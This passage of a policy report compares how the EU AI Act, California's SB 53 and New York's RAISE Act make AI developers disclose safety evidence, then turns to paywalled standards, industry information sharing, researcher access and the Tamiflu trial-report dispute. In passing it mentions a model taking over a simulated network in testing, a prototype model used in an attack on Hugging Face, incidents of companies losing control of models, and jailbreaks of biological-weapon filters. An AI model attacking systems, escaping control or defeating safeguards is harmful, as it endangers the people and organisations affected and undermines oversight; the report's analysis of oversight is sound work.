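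Courts and Congress could examine classified evidence in private. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the government restrict a model temporarily but requires disclosure and gives companies access to the courts. Several senators have written to the administration to ask about the framework. Judges and legislators would still need technical experts who had seen the evidence, had tested the model, and worked for neither the department that issued the order nor the company fighting it. AISI has the staff, the simulations and experience of testing Anthropic's models, but it can serve as a check on the US government only while that government and American companies let it use the models.

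## Disclosure rules in the European Union, California and New York

METR, Apollo Research and AISI could study models only because companies let them, and a company can withdraw permission. The European Union and California now require the largest AI developers to put their safety claims in writing, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. All three let developers withhold some evidence from the public, but they differ on who else sees it.

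A developer about to release a model might claim that its filters will stop the model from giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Anthropic relied on such filters, and for eleven months they did not run on contractors' conversations. This section uses the developer's claim to compare what each law would require the developer to write down and who would read it.

### The EU's confidential Model Report

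The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers specific to those models. A Code of Practice sets out how they can do so. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can show they comply with the Act by following it. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

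The safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires the developer to write a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. For the claim about biological weapons, the report would have to include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, with a safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold
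- all test results that bear on the risk, and how staff ran and scored the tests
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the regulator asks
- a description of the filters and their limitations
- any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or the developer's reasons for not using any

The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The developer must provide it by the time the model goes on the market and can redact it only where national security law requires. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report first and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The developer must update the report if it learns something that seriously undermines its justification. A company that found its biological filters had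 been off for some users might therefore have to correct its report to the AI Office, even if it told the public nothing.

The public gets much less. The developer has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. The Code doesn't require it to mark or explain these omissions, so readers might not notice that a failure rate for the filters was missing.

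An outsider can ask the Commission for the full report under the EU's general law on access to documents, and can go to court or to the European Ombudsman if the Commission refuses. But that law lets the Commission withhold the report to protect commercial interests, and the AI Act adds its own confidentiality duties.

### Outside evaluators under the Code

The Code requires developers to have independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with two exceptions. One exception applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

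The developer makes this judgment itself but must justify it in the Model Report. An outsider might disagree, as METR did about how much Claude Opus 4.5's good behaviour revealed about Opus 4.6. The AI Office could raise the same kind of doubt if the Model Report fully described how the two models differed, but someone with only the public summary probably could not.

The other exception applies if the developer looks early for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so the exception could matter a good deal in practice.

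When evaluators do take part, they must get "adequate access". The Code mentions activations, gradients, word probabilities, the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". It is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels because the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. The Code's glossary allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A developer that offers only queries and one that offers gradients could therefore both claim to comply, at least until the AI Office decides otherwise.

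Evaluators have clearer rights once a model is on the market. The Code requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and a version with minimal safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules on security and disclosure. They also can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk. Transluce's published terms with OpenAI set no such limit on delays. But the Code's rights apply only to versions on the market, so they would not help Transluce publish its results about internal-only models.

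### The AI Office's powers and first inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can now request information, request access to a model for its own evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global annual turnover. The Office still prefers to discuss problems with a company in "technical compliance dialogues" before using these powers.

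Detailed rules for evaluations followed on 10 August. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover the technical means developers must use to provide access to a model, and how the Commission selects independent experts and protects confidential information. The AI Office could therefore send an outside specialist to examine the biological filters, even one the developer would not have chosen.

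The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies.

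OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests about the summer's break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Office had asked AI companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

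By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) describes a possible defence for the companies, based on three of the Act's definitions. The Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A "provider" is someone who puts a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it may fall outside all three definitions.

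Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives that view some support, since signatories agree to manage risks during development as well as after release. It also requires the Model Report for a marketed model to describe how the developer uses that model to build others and, in broad terms, what it plans to do over the next six months. But the Code is voluntary, and a court would have to interpret the Act. If the companies' defence succeeds, the AI Office will have little power over the models that outsiders know least about.

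### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on publication. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The claim about biological weapons would normally appear in this report, often as part of a system card.

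SB 53 doesn't require the developer to use outside evaluators. A company that relied entirely on its own staff would comply by saying so. The EU Code requires more, but readers would at least learn from this disclosure that nobody independent had tested the filters.

The law also covers models that a company uses but does not release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This gives California a clearer claim than the EU to information about internal-only models, but the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public does not see them.

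Developers can redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a developer could remove the phrases that got past its biological filters, but would have to say it had removed details of successful attacks to protect public safety.

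A short description can also be inaccurate. In METR's view, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was actually commercially sensitive information. The difference could matter in a document required by SB 53, because the law permits redactions for trade secrets but not for everything a company considers commercially sensitive. The EU's wording is looser on this point.

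SB 53 gives outsiders no right to see the original text or to contest a redaction in court. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Developers have to keep the originals, so the attorney general could examine them if a dispute arose years later. But the law doesn't require developers to submit unredacted versions, so it is unclear how the state would learn that a redaction was unjustified.

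A developer can also avoid the redaction rule by never writing down the damaging detail. The law requires summaries, which always leave something out. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report omitted the uncertainty about research speed without any visible cut. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. That exemption could cover an honest failure to notice that some filters were off.

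### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which passed them as an amendment in early 2026. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general see developers' safety protocols with few redactions. The amended act drops the ban and adopts most of California's approach, including the published framework, the transparency report and the rules on redaction.

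New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, issue annual reports and write rules. That office may be the most important difference, because it could ask for more information about claims such as the one about biological filters without a new law. The act takes effect in January 2027, so it has produced no filings yet.

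### How the three regimes compare

The table describes the duties of large developers, and the EU column assumes that the developer has signed the Code.

| Question | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer write? | A full Model Report and, usually, a public summary | A framework, a transparency report for each release, and summaries of risk from internal use | Much the same as in California |
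| Who receives unredacted text? | The AI Office | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | As in California |
| What can it withhold from the public? | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other legal duties | As in California |
| Must it describe what it withheld? | No | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | As in California |
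| Must outsiders test the model? | Yes, with two exceptions | No, but the developer must disclose how far they took part | As in California |
| Who can act against the developer? | The AI Office | The attorney general | The attorney general; the new office can write further rules |
| What is the maximum fine? | 3% of global annual turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

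For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, equal to California's maximum for 1,500 violations. But California's rules are more useful to outsiders, because they can at least see where a developer has removed information and dispute its reasons.

A developer that sells its models in both the European Union and California has to satisfy both sets of rules, so the AI Office can compare the unredacted Model Report with the transparency report the company published in California. If the company claimed publicly that its filters worked reliably but listed serious gaps in the private report, the Office would have grounds to ask why.

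### Early evidence on compliance

Outsiders can't measure how well developers comply with the main EU duty, because they can't read the Model Reports. The AI Office was dissatisfied with the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a bad sign, but those were voluntary disclosures about particular incidents. The Act also makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which anyone can check. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that several major companies seemed slow to comply and that their disclosures remained vague. These public disclosures are weak evidence of the quality of the confidential reports, because companies that are vague in public may be more forthcoming with a regulator.

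In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used OpenAI's published safety framework to accuse the company of breaking California's SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company had rated as highly capable at cyberattacks, without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act independently over long periods, which it did not believe this model could do.

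The Midas Project could make its case from the framework and OpenAI's own description of the model, without special access. But it could not settle the dispute from those documents, because determining whether the model could work independently for long periods depended largely on OpenAI's tests, which the law did not entitle a watchdog to examine.

### Should the regulator check on the public's behalf?

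An advantage of the EU's approach is that companies have far fewer good reasons to hide evidence from a regulator than from the public. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors, for example, would be a weak reason to withhold evidence from an official who has a legal duty of confidentiality. The AI Office can also see reports from several developers, so it can notice when one company omits a test that the others consider essential. It can ask for the model itself if it doubts a company's report.

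How much the AI Office can check depends on what it asks for. If the biological filters failed in 1% of test conversations, five random transcripts would have only about a 5% chance of including a failure, compared with about 95% for 300 transcripts. The Code lets the Office demand a larger sample, but the Office needs staff to read the transcripts and a reason to suspect that the first five were not enough. Even a large sample would not reveal a platform that the company forgot to test.

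Staffing may be the tighter limit. Before the European Commission's AI Office gained its full powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 safety staff out of 200.

Critics of confidential filing can accept all this and still object that the public must now trust the regulator instead of the company. If the AI Office reads the report about the biological filters and does nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it was satisfied, had too few staff to investigate or wanted to avoid a dispute with the US government. They also can't learn from its mistakes. Even the names of the first companies the office questioned about the break-ins reached the public through journalists.

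The EU gives some independent experts a role through the AI Act's Scientific Panel, which has up to 60 members, most of whom work in universities. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a third of them can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse. A simple majority can issue a formal alert, which allows the Office to evaluate the model. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of their models. But its members have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission, so they can raise concerns with the regulator more easily than with the public.

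The AI Office could answer part of the objection without revealing secrets. For each model, it could publish the date it received the full report, whether it had tested the model itself, and whether it thought the developer's public summary was fair. METR already makes statements of this kind about Anthropic's redactions. Readers would still have to trust the Office's judgment, but they could see when it had made one and hold it responsible if it proved wrong. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in the first months of enforcement will influence whether developers take the Code seriously.

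### Federal proposals in the United States

No federal law requires outside testing of advanced AI models, and both the government's pre-release testing framework and the White House Accord are formally voluntary. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would do the most to give a regulator direct evidence. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing an advanced model. They would also have to provide materials such as code, training data and weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day.

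Anthropic has been promoting a different bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, which would help new organisations enter the field but could also make it easier for a developer to choose a lenient evaluator. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would hold most of the evidence for such a case, so the government's power would depend heavily on what it could make the company disclose.

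The draft would also override some state laws. If these included SB 53 and the RAISE Act, companies' duty to describe their redactions could end before the public had seen how well it works. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November Amodei outlined stronger legislation, with mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training.

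Like the federal whistleblower bill, any testing bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, but a new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

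## Paywalled standards, members-only sharing and account terms

Even when the law makes a developer publish its safety claims, an outsider who wants to check them may have to buy a document, join an organisation or keep the company's permission to use its product. These barriers also exist in many other industries.

### What an ISO certificate shows

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman, an accredited auditor, had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anyone who wants to read the standard's requirements has to buy it. ISO has charged roughly 200 Swiss francs for about 50 pages and lets people read only the opening parts, such as the scope and definitions, for free. The rules for certifiers are in a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which costs extra.

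ISO/IEC 42001, a paywalled standard, covers a company's procedures, not how safe its models are. The company must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself and have managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can leave out a control if it explains why in a "statement of applicability". The standard doesn't require the company to publish that statement or the certifier's report.

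Anthropic already had its certificate when its biological weapons filters stopped covering contractors' conversations. Nobody could have discovered that gap by reading the standard. A reader who pays 200 francs for it learns which questions the auditor should have asked, but not what the answers were. The paywall is therefore a much smaller obstacle than secrecy about the evidence, although the cost adds up for a journalist or volunteer who needs several standards.

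### Standards with legal weight

Free access matters more when a standard affects what the law requires. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves the technical details to "harmonised standards". Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these at the European Commission's request. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that if it approves a finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start by assuming that they comply with the matching parts of the Act. Anyone who suspected that a hiring system broke the law would need to know what the standard required.

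The standards were still unfinished when the Commission replied in February 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them, and the drafting committee has been writing a separate quality management standard for the AI Act. The most advanced general-purpose models come under different rules, and their Code of Practice is free to read.

Outsiders see little of the drafting. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are confidential. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, asked the Commission for one working group's minutes and the experts' affiliations. The Commission answered that it held no documents showing who the experts worked for. The Observatory then complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work.

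In its defence, the Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and that about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Its officials advise on the law but do not write the standards. The European Ombudsman thought important transparency issues remained, and in November asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Knowing who wrote a requirement helps people judge how much compliance with it is worth, though not whether a company complies.

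### The Public.Resource.Org ruling

The main court case on access to harmonised standards began in 2018, when two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards that support EU rules on toy safety and chemicals. According to the case note *Is it really all about the money?*, the Commission refused because disclosure would harm CEN's commercial interests, in this case its copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

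On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision (case C-588/21 P). It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires. The public interest in disclosure therefore outweighed CEN's commercial interests.

The Court did not decide whether copyright protects the standards. According to Euronews (2024), CEN and CENELEC said copyright could still limit how people copied and used the documents, while the applicants' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System".

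So far the change has been modest. National standards bodies set up platforms to provide access, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*. The European Commission offers standards through a portal that requires an EU login. In a decision on a later request, the European Commission (2025) offered a standard in German, explaining that its database had not consistently included ISO texts in every language. It also passed on a warning that disclosure did not affect intellectual property rules. Researchers can describe a standard's requirements in their own words, but they may not be free to post the whole text with notes on where a company falls short.

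The Court's reasoning would cover the AI Act standards once the Commission publishes references to them. It doesn't obviously extend to drafts, which have no legal effect yet, or to ISO/IEC 42001, which companies follow by choice.

### Two later cases

ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024 over its decision to release some of their standards. According to *Case T-631/24* (2025), a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, they argue that the Commission should have consulted them, considered whether the public interest is as strong for international standards as for harmonised ones, and assessed the effect on international relations. The case still appears to be pending. It could also affect access to AI standards, because European standards often incorporate ISO texts.

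The second case concerned an EU directive that limits tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide emissions from cigarettes and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that the ISO method took too little account of how smokers cover part of the filter. In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people must have free access to such standards and that the EU must pay for it (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). But the foundation had already been able to read the standards, so it could not insist on a different way of measuring.

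Outsiders could run into the same problem with AI. They might read a harmonised standard and find its accuracy test unrealistic, but a company that followed the standard would still benefit from the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard, after which the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the official reference to it. A researcher would have to persuade Parliament or a member state to object.

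### How sales fund the work

Standards bodies argue that sales of standards pay for coordinating committees and for editing, translating and updating the documents. Employers usually pay for the experts' time. If sales fell sharply, a standards body could ask governments for money or charge more for taking part. Higher charges would favour large companies and worsen the imbalance that Corporate Europe Observatory complains about. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the cigarette ruling because it left copyright protection untouched, and said they would keep investing in an open system.

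It isn't clear how much free access would reduce sales. In 2023 an American appeals court ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that had become law, for non-commercial use. The court found little evidence that years of posting had hurt the publishers' sales. Companies may still buy copies they can search, print and share among staff. Under the EU ruling, the EU also has to pay when it turns a private document into a legal obligation, which addresses part of the funding argument.

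Guillaume Roty, a Commission official, told a hearing in March 2026 that the Court's rulings meant standards should be "public, free, and accessible", according to highlights from the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee. In October the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists access to harmonised standards among the problems that led to the proposal. The proposal would also clarify the use of "common specifications", a fallback for when standards aren't ready, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission adopts these specifications as legal acts, so anyone could read them for free.

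### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

No fee gives an outsider access to what AI companies tell each other about their models' weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

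- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- worrying capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

Confidentiality has clear benefits here. A jailbreak is most dangerous before companies have fixed it, and a company is more likely to warn its rivals if the warning won't appear in the press. Some reports would also reveal trade secrets. Under competition law, rivals who discuss safety must also avoid coordinating on prices or product plans. Banks and power companies have long shared warnings about cyberattacks through similar private groups.

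The public mostly gets general accounts of good practice. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments describes approaches "used or considered by various FMF members", so a reader can't tell which company uses a given method, or whether any company has done more than consider it. The Forum says that members differ in how they use outside assessors, and that the complete records needed to repeat a test are often hard to get.

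Members-only sharing is the closest of the three barriers to secrecy about the evidence itself. Suppose one member warns another that a prompt gets past the biological filters on both their models, and they take two weeks to fix it. During those two weeks, both companies know that their public claims about the filters are wrong, while customers still believe them. Once the fix works, the companies have much less reason to hide the failure.

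The Forum could publish yearly totals of the warnings members exchanged, sorted by type and by how long the repairs took. Outsiders could not use the totals to check any one company's claim, but they could see how often safeguards fail after release, and attackers would learn little. All six members were large American companies when they signed the agreement, so foreign developers, universities and independent evaluators were not part of it.

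### Account terms and suspensions

Outsiders without a special agreement usually test models through an ordinary customer account, which the company can close. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, bans users from deliberately bypassing its safeguards to get harmful output unless Anthropic has given permission. Such rules have a purpose, because people can use even query access to extract training data or work out a model's characteristics, as Goyal and colleagues note. A company may not be able to tell from the prompts alone whether a user is a researcher or a criminal.

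Some researchers have lost access as a result. Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024 that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of film scenes. Midjourney banned Southen after he published his first results, and again after he opened a new account. In September 2024 Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was threatening to cut off users who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden chain of thought. Marco Figueroa, who managed a bug bounty programme for generative AI at Mozilla, said the warning he received hindered his safety research.

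Account suspensions can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. Suppose one jailbreak attempt in 200 works. A researcher who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly find at least one that succeeds. If the company suspends the account after 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 22%. A researcher who found nothing might then report that the safeguards held, when the main reason for the result was that the suspension ended the testing early.

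### The safe harbor proposal and what followed

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts for that work. A university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals, to keep criminals from abusing the technical safe harbor. Hundreds of people signed an accompanying open letter.

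Companies already had programmes that gave some researchers access, but Longpre and colleagues objected that a company can favour researchers it expects to be friendly. Vetting by universities would reduce that problem, though it would do less for researchers without an institution.

Later in 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a legal exemption for AI researchers who bypass technical protections. It thought their difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and control over accounts, not from the copyright rule. That left the matter largely to the companies. The table shows some of the measures three of them had introduced by early 2026.

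| Company | Protection or access for researchers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal protection for good-faith security research; up to $1,000 in credits for approved researchers; prizes for defeating biology safeguards | Participants in the biology contests had to sign nondisclosure agreements |
| Anthropic | Protection for people who report security flaws responsibly; free credits for some safety research; prizes for jailbreaks | Bypassing safeguards needs prior permission |
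| Google | Rewards for finding security flaws in AI products; credits for academics | The reward programme excludes jailbreaks |

These programmes protect security research better than research on how a model behaves. The prizes can also produce evidence that the public never sees, since a researcher who defeats OpenAI's biology safeguards may not be free to say how. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, published a broader safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith testers and to exempt them from conflicting terms of service. The strongest commitment now may be the EU Code of Practice, which rules out retaliation against qualifying evaluators and provides for free access to models on the market.

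Account terms hinder outside checks more than paywalls do, because they can stop a test altogether. Even full protection from enforcement of those terms would give researchers only black-box access.

### The price of large tests

Testing through an ordinary account also costs money. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks. That averages less than $2 a run, but long tasks can cost far more. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had spent $2,767 testing OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks, compared with about $109 for the older GPT-4o. Models that reason at length cost more to test because customers pay for the extra text they produce.

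Precise results are also expensive, because halving the margin of error takes about four times as many runs. In AISI's test, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of roughly 7% to 65%. With 100 attempts and the same 30% success rate, the range would be about 21% to 40%. If each attempt cost $100, an outsider would pay $10,000 instead of $1,000 for one result on one model, and would have to pay again for the next version.

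Cost is easier to overcome than secrecy because a foundation, a government or the developer can pay. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who have deep access with a larger number of outside auditors who see less but are more independent. Free credits would help the outside auditors most, and developers could provide them without revealing internal records.

Outsiders can also save money by repeating only the tests that matter most. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. To choose those tests, an outsider needs to know the company's scores and where it set the threshold. Without that information, the outsider may spend most of the budget on tests whose results were never in doubt.

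## How public bodies give researchers access to confidential data

Drug companies, statistics offices and social media platforms hold records that outsiders want to check but that they have called too sensitive to share. In each field, a public body now decides at least some requests for access. Researchers who read the full trial reports on one influenza drug found much less support for it than the published articles had suggested. But more than ten months after opening, an EU scheme for studying online platforms had approved no one.

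### The Tamiflu trial reports

Before the influenza pandemic of 2009, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu, a Roche drug. Health agencies expected it to prevent complications such as pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) traced most, and perhaps all, of the claims for these benefits to a 2003 article that pooled ten of Roche's own trials.

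Regulators disagreed about whether Tamiflu, Roche's flu drug, reduced complications from flu. The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that the trials did not show fewer complications, and made Roche say so on the label. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, said that Tamiflu made complications less likely. Doctors couldn't tell which regulator was right because the trial records were confidential.

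Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, had relied on the 2003 article in its own review. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that eight of the ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal. Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the data, and later for the clinical study reports, which companies write for regulators. Each report runs to hundreds or thousands of pages and includes the trial's protocol, analysis plan and detailed tables, most of which a journal article leaves out.

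Roche kept changing its reasons for refusing access. In October 2009 it said another group was already working on the data. It then offered access under a contract that would have made all the data confidential and barred the reviewers from revealing that the contract existed, so they declined to sign. On 8 December Roche publicly promised full reports within days. Over the next year and a half it supplied about 3,200 pages, which covered only parts of the ten reports and none of the other trials the reviewers had asked about. It said the reviewers had all the detail they needed, that some of them lacked objectivity, and that weighing a drug's benefits and risks was the regulators' job.

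The last argument was weaker than it sounded. Roche said it had made full data "available" to health authorities, but Doshi and colleagues learned that the European Medicines Agency had never received full reports on at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it hadn't asked for them.

In 2011, after a freedom of information request, the EMA released the reports it had. From those tens of thousands of pages, the reviewers learned of serious adverse events in trials whose published articles had reported none. Roche handed over the remaining reports in 2013. The finished review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), came out about four and a half years after the first request. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from about 7 days to 6.3, and caused more nausea and vomiting. The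 reviewers found no good evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital.

Other researchers dispute how Cochrane interpreted the trials. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (oseltamivir is Tamiflu's generic name) objects that its analysis included patients who turned out not to have influenza. If the drug shortens illness by 24 hours in infected patients and a third of the patients in a trial are not infected, the average benefit is only 16 hours. A Roche-funded meta-analysis found a benefit of about a day, but only in patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. *From neuraminidase inhibitors to novel mechanisms* also cites data on more than 29,000 patients with pandemic influenza, in which early treatment was associated with fewer deaths. Those patients were not randomly assigned to treatment, so the treated ones may have differed in other ways.

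Access to the reports therefore didn't end the argument, but it let new people join it using the same evidence. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, a 2023 review by a different team, used Roche's reports from the open database of the *BMJ*, a medical journal. It also found no clear reduction in hospital admissions. Nobody could recheck METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed in this way.

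### The court ruling on trial reports

The EMA had begun to change its policy before the Tamiflu dispute ended. Two Danish Cochrane researchers had asked it in 2007 for trial reports on two anti-obesity drugs, and the European Ombudsman criticised its refusal. In November 2010 the agency said it would routinely make trial reports public once it had reached a decision on a drug. It didn't publish the first ones until October 2016, and it suspended most publication from 2018 to 2023, after Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. Companies can propose redactions, but the agency decides whether to accept them.

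PTC Therapeutics, which makes a drug for a rare muscle disease, tested this approach in court. According to cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, another drug company had asked for PTC's trial report. The EMA decided in November 2015 to release it with some redactions, and PTC argued that the agency should have presumed the whole document confidential. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the EU's top court, agreed with PTC, but the judges did not.

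In January 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an EU body may presume that a type of document is confidential but doesn't have to (*The Court confirms the right of access to documents*, 2020). If the body examines the document instead of relying on that presumption, a company that objects must identify the passages concerned and explain how releasing them would harm it. The company must give this explanation before the body decides, and a general warning that someone might misuse the data is not enough.

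The ruling is directly relevant to AI because the same EU law on access to documents covers the Model Reports that developers send to the AI Office. If the Office examined a requested report passage by passage, the developer would have to explain how a rival could use details such as the failure rate of its biological filters. But the Office could instead presume that all Model Reports are confidential. The case also supports part of the companies' argument, because PTC's report went to a competitor and AI developers fear that theirs would too.

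### One researcher and the Five Safes

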